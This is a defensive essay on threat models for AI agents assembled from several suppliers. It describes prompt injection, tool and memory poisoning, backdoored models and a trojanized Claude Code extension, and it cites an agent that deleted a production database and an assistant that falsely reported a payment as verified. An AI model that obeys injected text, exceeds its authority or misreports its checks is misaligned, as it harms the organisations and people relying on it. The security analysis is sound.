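# A threat model for AI agents built from several suppliers' components and exposed to untrusted content

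## The deployment, its parties and the five assumptions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out. A chatbot only answers with text, but an agent can also search a mailbox, edit a file, run code or send money, and it often takes many such steps before reporting back. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in information from its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

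An organisation often builds little of the agent it uses. One company trains and hosts the model, another publishes the software around it, and others provide the connections to email, accounts or databases. The agent reads documents and messages that none of these companies wrote. Its security depends on parties that may have no contract with one another. A threat model is the usual way to write down what each of them could do wrong.

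### How an agent works

The base model is the trained language model that chooses each step. Its provider often runs it and sells access over an API, a programming interface that other software can call. The model takes in text and puts out text, and the agent framework, or harness, handles everything else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines the harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and an execution environment. The guide warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on.

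A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The model's only information about a tool is its description, which contains a name, text on what the tool does and when to call it, and a schema of its parameters. Many frameworks obtain these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol in which the agent acts as the client and each tool provider runs a server. An agent may also load skills, which are packages of instructions for a task, sometimes with code.

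One round of work then goes as follows.

1. The framework assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read: the developer's instructions, the user's request, anything saved from earlier sessions, and the tool descriptions.
2. The model reads the context and returns either an answer or a proposed call, which names a tool and fills in its parameters.
3. The framework checks the proposal against whatever rules it has and executes the call, using credentials that the framework or the tool server holds.
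4. The framework adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer text and proposes the next step.

The rounds stop when the model returns an answer instead of a call, or when the framework reaches a limit on steps.

In this loop the model only proposes calls, so a framework or tool server can stop an action by refusing the call, whatever text led the model to propose it. The weak point is the path by which retrieved content returns to the model. This content (documents, messages, web pages and tool results) enters the same context as the instructions, and as Chu notes, frameworks typically don't mark how far the model should trust it.

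### A purchasing assistant

A hypothetical company gives its purchasing department an AI assistant. One firm hosts the model, a second publishes the open-source framework, a third makes the email connector, and a fourth runs the accounting tool server. The assistant reads emails and contracts from vendors, the firms that sell the company goods. It acts with an employee's credentials and may pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros. Larger payments stop at an approval gate, where an action waits for a decision made outside the agent.

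Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the paper vendor. The model proposes a mailbox search, the framework runs it, and the connector returns an email with an invoice for 1,840 euros and a bank account number. The model then proposes a payment and copies the amount and account number into the parameters. The credentials are valid and the amount is below the limit, so the accounting server pays. Every component has worked as its maker intended, but the money has gone to an account number that came from a stranger's email and that nobody at the company has looked at.

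The employee has given the agent delegated authority, which is everything it is able and permitted to do on her behalf. This authority can easily exceed what the task requires. If her login also gives access to the vendor records, a call from the assistant may be able to change them, although nobody intended this when the company set the assistant up to pay invoices.

### What a threat model states

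OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, defines a threat model as a structured representation of all the information that affects an application's security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* breaks the work into four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, how its makers will respond, and whether their response was good enough. In practice, a usable threat model covers what its owner wants to protect and from whom, what the attacker can do, and what the owner assumes about everyone else.

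For the purchasing assistant, the things to protect are the company's money, its contract terms, the contents of the mailbox and the accuracy of the accounts. Chu offers four dimensions for describing an attacker precisely: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Someone who emails a forged invoice has an external position, since he can place content where the agent will read it but has no access to the system. His knowledge is limited to the system's inputs and outputs. His goal is to violate integrity by making the agent act wrongly, and he may try once or keep at it for months. Someone who has taken over the accounting server's release process has a supply-chain position, and the company would need quite different controls against him.

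The assumptions about everyone else determine which of these cases the design has to handle. If the company assumes that its vendors' emails are honest, the forged invoice falls outside the threat model and no control has to catch it. But a company that trusts no outside party cannot use a hosted model or read its mail. Useful assumptions fall between these extremes, and the people who write them should be able to justify how much trust they chose.

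### The five assumptions

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, published one such set in June 2026. Their paper proposes a machine-readable record of what a deployed agent can access, remember, change and delegate. It is meant to sit on top of the software bill of materials (SBOM), the inventory of components and dependencies that many software producers already keep. The threat model behind the proposal assumes that:

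- different parties may supply the base model, the agent framework and the tools;
- retrieved content may be untrusted;
- tool descriptions may be stale, or someone may have modified them maliciously;
- users may not understand the full authority they have delegated to an agent;
- investigators may need to reconstruct, after an incident, why an external action occurred.

The five assumptions are different kinds of claims, so evidence bears on them differently. The assumptions about suppliers and retrieved content concern who deserves trust. The one about tool descriptions concerns the accuracy of documentation, and it can hold without an attacker, for example when a server's maker changes what a function does and forgets to update the text. The assumption about users concerns human understanding, which surveys and experiments can test but a software scan can't settle. The assumption about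 investigators is closer to a requirement than a description. It requires the deployment to keep evidence, and it would stand even if every party were honest, because a company whose assistant pays the wrong vendor by mistake still has to find out how it happened.

All five assumptions are worded with "may", which makes them easy to accept and hard to refute, since a single malicious document or confused user is enough to confirm one. It is harder to determine how often each condition holds, how much harm follows when it does, and how much effort it takes to design for it. A company could accept all five and still decide that an assistant with a 50-euro limit does not need elaborate logs.

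### What the attacker can do

Dutta and Moharir list seven actions open to an attacker. Several of them need no access to the company's network.

An attacker can inject instructions into a document that the agent will retrieve. For example, a vendor's contract might contain an instruction in white type to send future payments to a new account. If the model follows that instruction as though its user had written it, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. An attacker can also poison tool metadata. If he controls the accounting server, he can rewrite the description of the payment function so that the model also sends a copy of each invoice to an outside address. This is usually called tool poisoning.

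Other actions on the list misuse the assistant's authority. An attacker who can steer the assistant may exploit overbroad credentials, for instance by having it edit vendor records that the employee's login happens to give access to. The attacker may also trigger an unsafe action through a legitimate tool, as when a forged invoice for 4,900 euros leads to a payment that the accounting server carries out correctly. Finally, the attacker may exploit a missing approval. Three forged invoices of 4,900 euros each stay below the approval threshold and cost the company 14,700 euros, unless it also limits the total.

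An attacker who contaminates an assistant's persistent memory can plant an attack that takes effect later. For example, a message induces the assistant to save a note that a certain vendor's invoices need no further checks, and the fraudulent invoice arrives weeks later. Sotiropoulos (2026), co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a similar scenario in the slide deck *Agentic Security*. A poisoned memory entry shapes an assistant's check of the policy requirements. The assistant says it has "verified" them and declares a supplier payment safe, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. The scenario is an illustration and names no company, but it shows that an approval gate can fail when the person who decides is given false information.

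The remaining action, abuse of trust between agents, does not yet apply to the purchasing assistant because it works alone. It would apply if the company added a second agent to review contracts and the assistant accepted that agent's approvals without checking them.

The list has no separate entry for an attacker who replaces the model or the framework itself, although Dutta and Moharir include supply-chain compromise among the risk scenarios in their evaluation. They intend the bill of materials to give reviewers a structured view of the authority within which an attack or a failure could do damage, and do not assume that it prevents attacks by itself. For example, a record of the purchasing assistant would show that it can pay 5,000 euros without approval, but would not block the payment.

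### Other published threat models

Two widely circulated documents cover much of the same material. OpenAI published its guide in August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) lists ten classes of risk, numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

| Assumption | OpenAI | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different suppliers | Present: tools, connectors and skills form a supply chain | Present: ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
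| Untrusted content | Present: one of five core principles | Present: ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, and ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Stale or malicious tool descriptions | Partly: changes to actions or schemas need a fresh review | Partly: poisoned components fall under ASI04 |
| Users who misjudge the authority they give | Implied | Nearest entries: ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, and ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
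| Need to reconstruct events | Present: a minimum set of evidence to collect | No entry of its own |

The sources agree closely on suppliers and on content. The Top 10's entry on supply chains starts from nearly the same premise as Dutta and Moharir. The newsletter writer disesdi quotes the entry's wording as "agents, tools, and related artefacts they work with are provided by third parties". This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because OpenAI cites the Top 10.

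Outdated descriptions get less attention than malice. OpenAI comes closest to addressing them with its example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update. Dutta and Moharir would count that as authority drift, a change in what a deployed agent can or may do, which can happen while its model and code stay the same. The longer catalogue of threats in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) includes outdated components under supply-chain compromise, but does not mention descriptions specifically.

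The assumption about users has the least support in these documents. OpenAI stresses that a tool connection is not permission to use every capability behind it, but it addresses this point to security teams and makes no claim about what ordinary users believe. ASI09 concerns people who trust an agent's output too much, which is a different mistake. An employee can doubt every recommendation the assistant makes and still not know that her login lets it edit vendor records. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named case to six of their ten entries, but not to ASI09.

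The Top 10 does not list a lack of evidence after an incident as a risk, but Sotiropoulos recommends thorough logging as a remedy, and OWASP's longer catalogue has a separate entry for "Repudiation & Untraceability". The difference is mostly in how the lists classify the problem. A missing log does not fit naturally in a list of attacks because it does no harm until something else has gone wrong.

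Both documents also go beyond the five assumptions by covering agents that err without an attacker's involvement. ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers agents that depart from their purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with the Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos traces the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had made up. OpenAI wants controls that hold when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Dutta and Moharir speak of "attacks and failures" but make no explicit assumption about a model that errs unprompted. The difference between an attack and an unprompted error hardly matters for the payment limit, which applies in either case. It matters more to an investigator, who may search the retrieved content for an attacker's instruction when there was none.

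Chu divides the parties into six classes of actor and gives each a level of trust. Developers have the highest trust, followed by operators and then users. Peer agents have as much as their role gives them, the environment has the lowest, and supply-chain actors are assumed to have none. Chu treats users as possible attackers who may type malicious instructions, whereas Dutta and Moharir treat them as people who may not know what they have handed over. Both views apply to the purchasing assistant, because an employee might misunderstand it or use it to steal. Chu's classes are harder to apply to the four component suppliers. Chu lists tampering with the model during training as a risk from developers and a backdoor in the finished model as a risk from supply-chain actors, so the firm that hosts the assistant's model could belong to either class and have either the highest trust or none.

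## When the model, the framework and the tools have different suppliers

For the company with the purchasing assistant, working out what each supplier could change without telling it, and which of those changes it could detect, is more useful than assigning each supplier a general level of trust. A supplier can be reliable in one respect and not in another. In their first assumption, Dutta and Moharir name the suppliers of the model, the framework and the tools. The table adds the marketplace or package registry from which the company downloads software, because a recent attack on a coding agent came through one.

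| Supplier | Can change without notice | The company can verify | If dishonest | If compromised | If careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | The weights behind a model name, their numerical precision, the routing of requests | The model name in the reply; answers to its own test prompts | Serves a cheaper model than the one it sells | An intruder reads the company's mail or alters replies | A routing error sends requests to a weaker model |
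| Framework publisher | Any new release, if updates install automatically | The source code and the hash of the installed version | Hides code that sends credentials out | A stolen release key delivers a poisoned update | An update drops a check on tool calls |
| Email connector maker | The package, if the agent always loads the latest one | The hash of a package that runs on company machines | Copies the mailbox | An intruder swaps account numbers in the results | A bug returns the wrong vendor's email |
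| Accounting server operator | All its code and every tool description | The descriptions it sends; payments on the bank statement | Diverts payments | An intruder diverts payments | A function that drafted payments now sends them |
| Marketplace or registry | The copy that a user downloads | Whether that copy matches one from another source | Distributes an altered copy | An intruder replaces a genuine package | Staff miss a malicious upload |

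Where the code runs largely determines what the company can verify. The company can read, hash and freeze code on its own machines. The accounting server runs elsewhere, so its operator could replace the whole program between two invoices without changing the server's address.

An MCP server can change without the company's involvement unless someone freezes its version, which developers call pinning. According to a white paper by the security firm Noma, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), MCP servers set to load the latest version fetch new packages every time the agent starts. The email connector could therefore change when the agent restarts, even though it runs on the company's own machine. Skills, by contrast, are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand. Pinning also delays security fixes until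 someone approves an update.

### Which model is answering

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces. A company that runs such a model can check its copy of the weights with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. In practice, nobody can construct a different file with the same string, so if the company's string matches the one the developer published, the company has the file the developer released. A match doesn't show that the model is safe, and it doesn't cover the software that runs the weights, which can change the model's answers.

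The purchasing assistant uses a closed model behind an API, so the company receives only answers and a model name that the host's software fills in. The host could publish a hash of the weights, but the company would have no copy of the weights to check it against.

The host could instead sign a statement that a particular model version answered a particular request. The signature would establish that someone with the host's signing key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The company could show the statement in a contract dispute, and would notice if the stated version changed from one week to the next. But the signature would not establish that the statement is true. A dishonest host could sign a false statement, and a careless one would sign whatever version its configuration names, even if a routing error had sent the request to another model. A true statement would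 still not rule out harmful behaviour in the named version. Signed evidence about how someone built a piece of software has similar limits.

A host has a financial reason to substitute a smaller or less precise model, which costs less to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested for this in *Model Equality Testing* (ICLR 2025) by comparing answers from 31 commercial API endpoints that offered Meta's open Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. At 11 of the endpoints, the answers followed a different statistical distribution. This doesn't prove fraud, because reduced precision or a software bug can have the same effect, but customers of those endpoints were not getting quite the model that Meta had released.

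The test needs the original weights as a reference. For a closed model, the company can only compare this month's answers with last month's, which may show that something changed but not what. Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting subtle changes and hosts that substitute another model only some of the time. For example, if a host diverts one request in a hundred at random, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of 100 test prompts will reach the substitute. Even if one does, a single answer is rarely enough to reveal the substitution.

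Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that measures the software and weights it loads and signs the measurement. With such hardware, the company would rely on the chip maker's design rather than on the host's claim about the version. It would know that the weights had not changed, but it still would not know how the model behaves.

The evidence on substitution comes mainly from open models that other firms host. It does not show that any developer of a closed model has secretly replaced that model with another.

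### Models with a hidden trigger

A model can also be exactly the version its supplier names and still contain a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a trigger appears and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes this as a conditional policy. In simplified form:

- the system follows the malicious policy if T(x, e, m, h) = 1;
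- the system follows the normal policy if T(x, e, m, h) = 0.

Here T is the trigger condition, x the current input, e the environment (including retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m the persistent memory and h the state of the harness. In a backdoored model, the weights contain the rule that connects the trigger to the bad behaviour. Matsuoka points out that poisoned memory or a poisoned skill can produce the same behaviour even when the model's weights are clean.

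The trigger may depend on the tools and the harness, so tests in a chat window can miss it. For example, a backdoored model might copy account numbers correctly in every test and alter them only when a payment tool is present. Matsuoka concludes that chat tests cannot certify how a model behaves inside a different harness. The model may also come from a chain of suppliers, and Matsuoka lists several parties who could plant a backdoor, including the original developer, someone who later fine-tunes or compresses the model, and an outsider who contaminates its training data.

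The recent evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Chu cites BackdoorLLM (2025), a benchmark with eight ways of planting backdoors, and NeuroStrike (2026), which attacks individual neurons in models and which Chu says survives safety training. When researchers poison a model themselves, they show that the technique works, but not that any vendor has used it. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the full sequence he worries about, in which a dormant implant reaches many agents, a trigger activates it and the agents do correlated damage.

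I don't take this to mean that backdoors are too unusual to matter, since a successful one would be hard to find. But the company has little reason to spend most of its effort scanning model weights. Matsuoka notes that a hidden policy without authority may do nothing, while an ordinary model in a harness with too many privileges can cause substantial harm. Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another, so scanning the model would not find a poisoned connector. A control can still limit the damage from an attack it cannot detect. For example, a payment limit caps each payment that a backdoor can cause.

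### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace for Cursor, a code editor, distributed a malicious version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, the extension was available for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic had not developed it.

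OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the trojanized extension differed from the real one in only one file, which had 66 lines of code inserted at the start. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), those lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without any action by the user. They added the attacker's key for SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and tried to open a tunnel to the attacker's server. They also sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or cloud credentials.

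The figure of 5,000 users is an upper limit on exposure. Remote login failed on many computers because switching on SSH needed administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that the malware still planted its key, installed itself to run at startup and sent information about the machine. Uninstalling the extension was not enough to undo this.

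Users had little chance of noticing, because the name and the marketplace were both right. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." A company could have caught the change by comparing the download with a copy from another source, but few companies do this for every update of an editor extension. Cursor was in a better position to catch it, because it controlled the copy that people received and could have checked it against Anthropic's. Sharma suggested monitoring behaviour, since a coding extension has no good reason to plant SSH keys.

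Specialists also needed time to work out which supplier had failed. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) presents the findings of Phorion, the security firm that discovered the backdoor. Early coverage wrongly placed the malicious package on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors use. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*, Phorion revised its report on 31 October to correct the marketplace's name and add a second malicious version. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor had not explained how the intruder got in, and that Anthropic said nobody had compromised its systems or its employees' laptops.

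In this case Anthropic made both the agent software and the Claude models behind it. The attack still succeeded because a third company distributed the software. If the first assumption covered only the makers of components, it would leave out the distributor, so a deployer should include the distributor in the threat model too.

Checking a copy against the publisher's official version also has limits, because the official version may itself contain an attack. According to Help Net Security's summary of the Noma paper, an attacker hijacked the Amazon Q extension, another coding assistant, through a malicious pull request, which is a proposed change to source code. The change contained instructions for the agent to wipe local files and cloud resources. If a publisher accepts and releases such a change, copies that contain the attack will match the official version.

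### The dispute over MCP's STDIO interface

Everyone agreed that something had gone wrong in the Cursor case, but a separate dispute in April 2026 was about whether there was a fault at all and which supplier should deal with it.

In MCP's local mode, STDIO, the framework starts a tool server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. Someone has to give the framework the command that starts the server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how researchers at the security vendor OX Security replaced this command with arbitrary operating-system commands in an agent called GPT Researcher. The machine ran them even when the server then failed to start. The researchers first suspected an adapter by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and then traced the behaviour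 to Anthropic's original MCP code.

According to OX, LangChain and Anthropic both called this expected behaviour. Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this "a valid security vulnerability" because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy, advising caution with STDIO adapters and stating that developers are responsible for securing their code.

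Anthropic has a reasonable point, since a function that starts programs will start whatever program it is given, and a legitimate tool server can be almost any program. But its argument works best when the person who approves the command owns the machine. If a hosted service lets strangers fill in the command, a stranger approves it and the service's server runs it. OX says that it executed commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, and that its work led to ten entries rated high or critical in the public vulnerability catalogue. Its researchers argued that "developers are not security engineers," so the protocol's owner should fix the problem once instead of leaving it to tens of thousands of implementers.

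I find OX more persuasive on the practical question. If experienced teams repeatedly expose a dangerous function to strangers, a safer default would prevent more harm than a warning. I am more cautious about OX's estimate of 200,000 servers at risk, because it describes potential exposure and OX benefits from concern about that exposure. Whoever is right, the company with the purchasing assistant cannot count on its suppliers to fix this. It needs to restrict who can edit the framework's list of tool servers, because anyone who can edit that list may be able to run commands on the company's machine.

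### When malware uses a clean agent

Unlike the attacks described so far, the Nx compromise didn't need a flaw or a malicious change in the agent. Nx is a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, and in August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. When installed, these versions ran a script that looked for AI coding agents already on the developer's computer, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. The script started the agents with options that switch off permission prompts, and told them to search the disk for wallets, keys and other secrets. It then uploaded what it had collected to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

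Nobody had tampered with the agents or their models. A perfect hash check of the weights and a valid signature on the framework would both have passed. The agents had access to the developer's files because the developer had it, and any program running under the same login could start them. (This is close to what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.)

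A well-trained model might usefully refuse to search for someone's passwords, but this would not have made the computer safe, because the script also collected access tokens by itself. The purchasing assistant's threat model should therefore include other software on the same machine. An unrelated program that can start the assistant under the employee's login may be able to make payments with it.

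### How many components have a traceable owner

A company can't judge from single cases how often it will meet a component that it cannot trace or check. OX Security tried to measure this between July and October 2026. Its study, *Plug and Pray*, searched 542,207 open-source components for suspicious ones, covering the package registries npm and PyPI, MCP servers, and agent skills.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX could find a source owner for 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of npm packages. OX also found that 67 percent ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where outsiders cannot verify the deployed code, and that 82 percent were malicious in the first version it observed.

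These percentages are easy to misread because some lack a clear denominator. Prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22 percent of *flagged* MCP servers, and code that runs on installation or import appeared in 16 percent. Flagged servers had already drawn suspicion, so these figures don't apply to all MCP servers. The 82 percent makes sense only as a share of the servers that OX judged malicious. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report whether OX counted all servers or only suspicious ones for its ownership and infrastructure figures. If it counted only suspicious ones, the owners of ordinary servers may well be easier to find.

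OX has a commercial interest in finding existing checks inadequate, but its results suggest a practical distinction between components that were altered after a clean release and those that were malicious from their first version. In the Cursor case, the extension had a clean version, so a comparison could have exposed the added lines. A component that was always malicious has no clean version to compare it with, and pinning it only preserves the malicious code, so a company has to examine it before installing it. If the component is a server on the publisher's own infrastructure, the company can observe its behaviour but cannot inspect what produces it, as with a closed model.

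### Buying everything from one supplier

The company could respond by buying the model, the framework and the tools from one large provider. It would then have one firm to vet, one contract and one place to report a fault. Two suppliers could no longer each treat a weakness as the other's responsibility, as might happen with STDIO. A large provider may also have a better security team than the maker of a small email connector.

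The provider still has suppliers of its own, however, and the company usually can't see them. The provider's software depends on packages from elsewhere and may reach users through somebody else's marketplace. The emails and contracts the assistant reads still come from strangers. Having the same firm run the model, enforce the limits and keep the logs also creates a new risk, since one intruder or one bad update could affect all three. Matsuoka's concern about correlated failure applies too, because if many customers use an identical agent, a fault can reach them all at once.

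OpenAI divides responsibility differently for enterprise-managed and platform-managed agents. With an enterprise-managed agent, the company runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and manages the credentials and access rules, while the provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. With a platform-managed agent, the provider also runs the framework and takes on more responsibility for the security of the service, for the infrastructure and for keeping customers separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach, what authority it has and when an action needs approval. If the platform stores credentials, it has to protect them, but the company has to limit the access they give.

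Many deployments mix the two. If the purchasing assistant ran on a provider's platform but used an accounting connector on the company's own server, the company would still be responsible for that connector, even though the remote agent calls it.

Under both arrangements, OpenAI holds the organisation that deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. This division suits OpenAI, which sells models and agent services, but it is still a sensible default because only the deploying organisation knows which payments it wants to make. However, it can leave the organisation responsible for something it cannot inspect. OpenAI accepts that customers may be unable to inspect parts of the infrastructure, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. An organisation should ask for this evidence before signing the contract, while it can still choose another provider.

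Even if one supplier provided everything else, I would keep the limit on payments separate. The company could ask its bank to enforce a daily limit on the account the assistant uses. The bank does not need to know which model proposed a payment or whether someone altered the framework, and the limit would hold even if every part of the agent failed at once.

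## Tool descriptions that are out of date or malicious

The accounting server gives the purchasing assistant its functions and the text that describes them. A programmer who doubts a description can read the code or make a test call. The model usually has only the description to rely on, so whoever writes it has some influence over what the assistant does.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of tool descriptions affects which server a model chooses. The study collected ten groups of five real MCP servers that do the same job, such as five file-system servers, and rewrote one server's descriptions in each group to be accurate, complete and clear. When gpt-4o-mini chose among the five servers for 1,000 requests, it picked the rewritten one 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. That model was already old and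 small when the study appeared, so the exact figure may not carry over to current models. The effect helps honest developers who document their work, but it also lets a malicious server attract calls just by having a better description than its rivals.

A tool's description can also do harm when the model never calls the tool. Every description is in the context from the start, so text in a currency converter's description can affect how the model uses a payment tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites such an attack, in which the model never calls the poisoned tool.

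### Four faults

A tool description can be incomplete, out of date, malicious from the start, or changed after approval. The two obvious checks are to compare the description with the tool's code and with the version the company approved earlier, but neither check finds all four faults.

| Fault | Example on the accounting server | Comparing the text with the code | Comparing the text with the approved text |
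|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The text omits that the payment function also emails the vendor | Finds it | Misses it, because the approved text had the same gap |
| Stale | The text says "drafts a payment", but an update made the code send it | Finds it | Misses it, because the text is the same |
| Malicious from the start | The text tells the model to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address | May miss it, because the code can do exactly what the rest of the text says | Misses it, because the company approved the malicious text |
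| Changed after approval | The same instruction appears a month after the company approved the server | May miss it, for the same reason | Finds it if the text changed |

The faults can overlap. If an intruder changes the payment function but not its description, the description is out of date and the tool has changed after approval. The company can run the first check only where it has the code, so it can't run it on the hosted accounting server.

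### When a stale description does the work of an attack

Suppose the accounting server offers a function described as preparing a payment for review. Its operator changes the function to send payments immediately, because most customers asked for that, but forgets to update the description. The employee asks the assistant to prepare this month's payments for her to review. The model chooses this function based on its description, and the function sends the payments before she has seen them. The assistant's log would look the same if a dishonest operator had made the description and the code differ on purpose.

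*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real tool that places orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order, but the code submits the order directly. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the tool's author lied, planned the approval step and never built it, or removed it in a later version.

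The company needs to know the cause because the right response depends on it. Whatever the cause, it should first stop the assistant from calling the function and try to recover the money. If the operator made a mistake, correcting the description and checking the other functions may be enough. If the operator or an intruder did it deliberately, the company has to replace every credential the server has held, treat all the data it received as stolen, and keep the evidence. It should also check anything else it installed from the same publisher. Treating every mismatch as deliberate would be unworkable, since mismatches are common and most probably have innocent causes.

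An outdated description usually misleads the model only about the tool it describes, but a malicious one can also make the model misuse other tools. For example, an attacker can write a description that tells the model to read a file with one tool and send the contents elsewhere with another, so the damage may come from tools that work exactly as documented.

### How often the text and the code disagree

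Shi and colleagues published the most direct measurement in June 2026. They compare the functions that a description claims with the functions in the code, and the side effects that it discloses with the ones the code produces. In simplified form, a tool is inconsistent if at least one of these holds:

- F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), where F is what the tool does for its caller;
- E(actual) contains an effect that is missing from E(claimed), where E is the set of changes, costs and data transfers that come with a call.

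The program DCIChecker first searches a server's source code for tools and extracts each tool's name, parameter schema and description. It then follows the tool's function into the other functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and collects their code along with any sensitive operations, such as web requests. Finally, it gives the text and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks separately whether they are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, it uses another prompt to weigh the two explanations and decide.

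The researchers use two questions because a model tends to agree with the way a question is worded. On 400 real tools that they labelled by hand, asking only about consistency found 47 percent of the inconsistent tools. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent.

The researchers ran DCIChecker on 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, which together contained 19,200 tools. Of those tools, 2,170 had no description. The checker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93 percent of all the tools and 11.2 percent of the 17,030 with a usable description and code. About 35 percent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, and 183 servers accounted for 60 percent of the cases.

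In the hand-labelled sample, the checker was wrong about 8 of the 200 tools it had called inconsistent and 5 of the 200 it had called consistent. Shi and colleagues therefore report that it finds 97 percent of inconsistent tools. But half of the sample came from tools the checker had flagged, which are much rarer in the full collection. If 2.5 percent of all "consistent" verdicts are wrong, as in the sample, the checker missed about 380 tools, or about one inconsistent tool in six, and the true share of inconsistent tools is closer to 13 percent of the usable ones. Five errors are too few to make this estimate precise, but they suggest that the published share is more likely too low than too high.

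Most of the mismatches would only waste a user's time. The most common type, at 35 percent, was a description that promised more than the code could do. One tool advertised weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. About a quarter of the cases involved undisclosed side effects, which matter more for security. For example, a tool that claimed to convert PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service. Another, which claimed only to repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. Existing security scanners miss most inconsistent tools. Of the 197 that the researchers had confirmed, Agent Scan, made by the security company Snyk, flagged 50, and MCP-Shield flagged 21.

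These figures don't measure how often descriptions become out of date. The checker examines one version of the text and one version of the code, so it can't distinguish a description that was once accurate from one that was never accurate.

Wang and colleagues have the same difficulty in their broader study of description quality, from February 2026. They collected 10,831 servers in March 2025, only months after MCP's introduction, and used gpt-4o-mini to sort the problems into 18 kinds. The most common was a tool name that other tools also used, with 7,894 cases. Descriptions also gave parameters the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, omitted behaviour in 931 and omitted side effects in 773. For the purchasing assistant, a wrong parameter meaning could turn a payment of 18.40 euros into one of 1,840 euros, if the description specifies cents and the code reads the amount as euros. The researchers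 acknowledge that their method cannot detect a description that was accurate when written but became outdated after the code changed, and they suggest tracking descriptions over time.

### Missing safety annotations

MCP also lets developers add annotations to a tool. These are short machine-readable hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. A framework could use them to decide which calls need a person's approval, but many developers leave them out.

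Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026. He drew 400 at random from a subset of 7,258 active servers that users install from npm and run on their own machines, and tried each once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 completed the first exchange of messages. Of the rest, 53 needed credentials, 2 were unavailable, and 150 failed for other reasons, mostly because they never started.

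The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8 percent of these had no safety annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated all of them and the other 122 annotated none. Afsar also tested a smaller set of well-known servers with the same program and found that 41.5 percent of their tools had no annotations, so studies of popular servers may underestimate how often annotations are missing. His larger sample leaves out hosted servers and those distributed by other routes, where the rate could be different.

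None of the 2,766 tools had a seriously malformed parameter schema. Developers evidently take care over what the software needs to run and skip what is optional. If an annotation is missing, a cautious framework can treat the tool as if it might change or delete something. A wrong annotation is worse, because a framework that relies on it may let a destructive call through without anyone approving it. Afsar did not test whether the annotations he found were true.

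### How descriptions change over time

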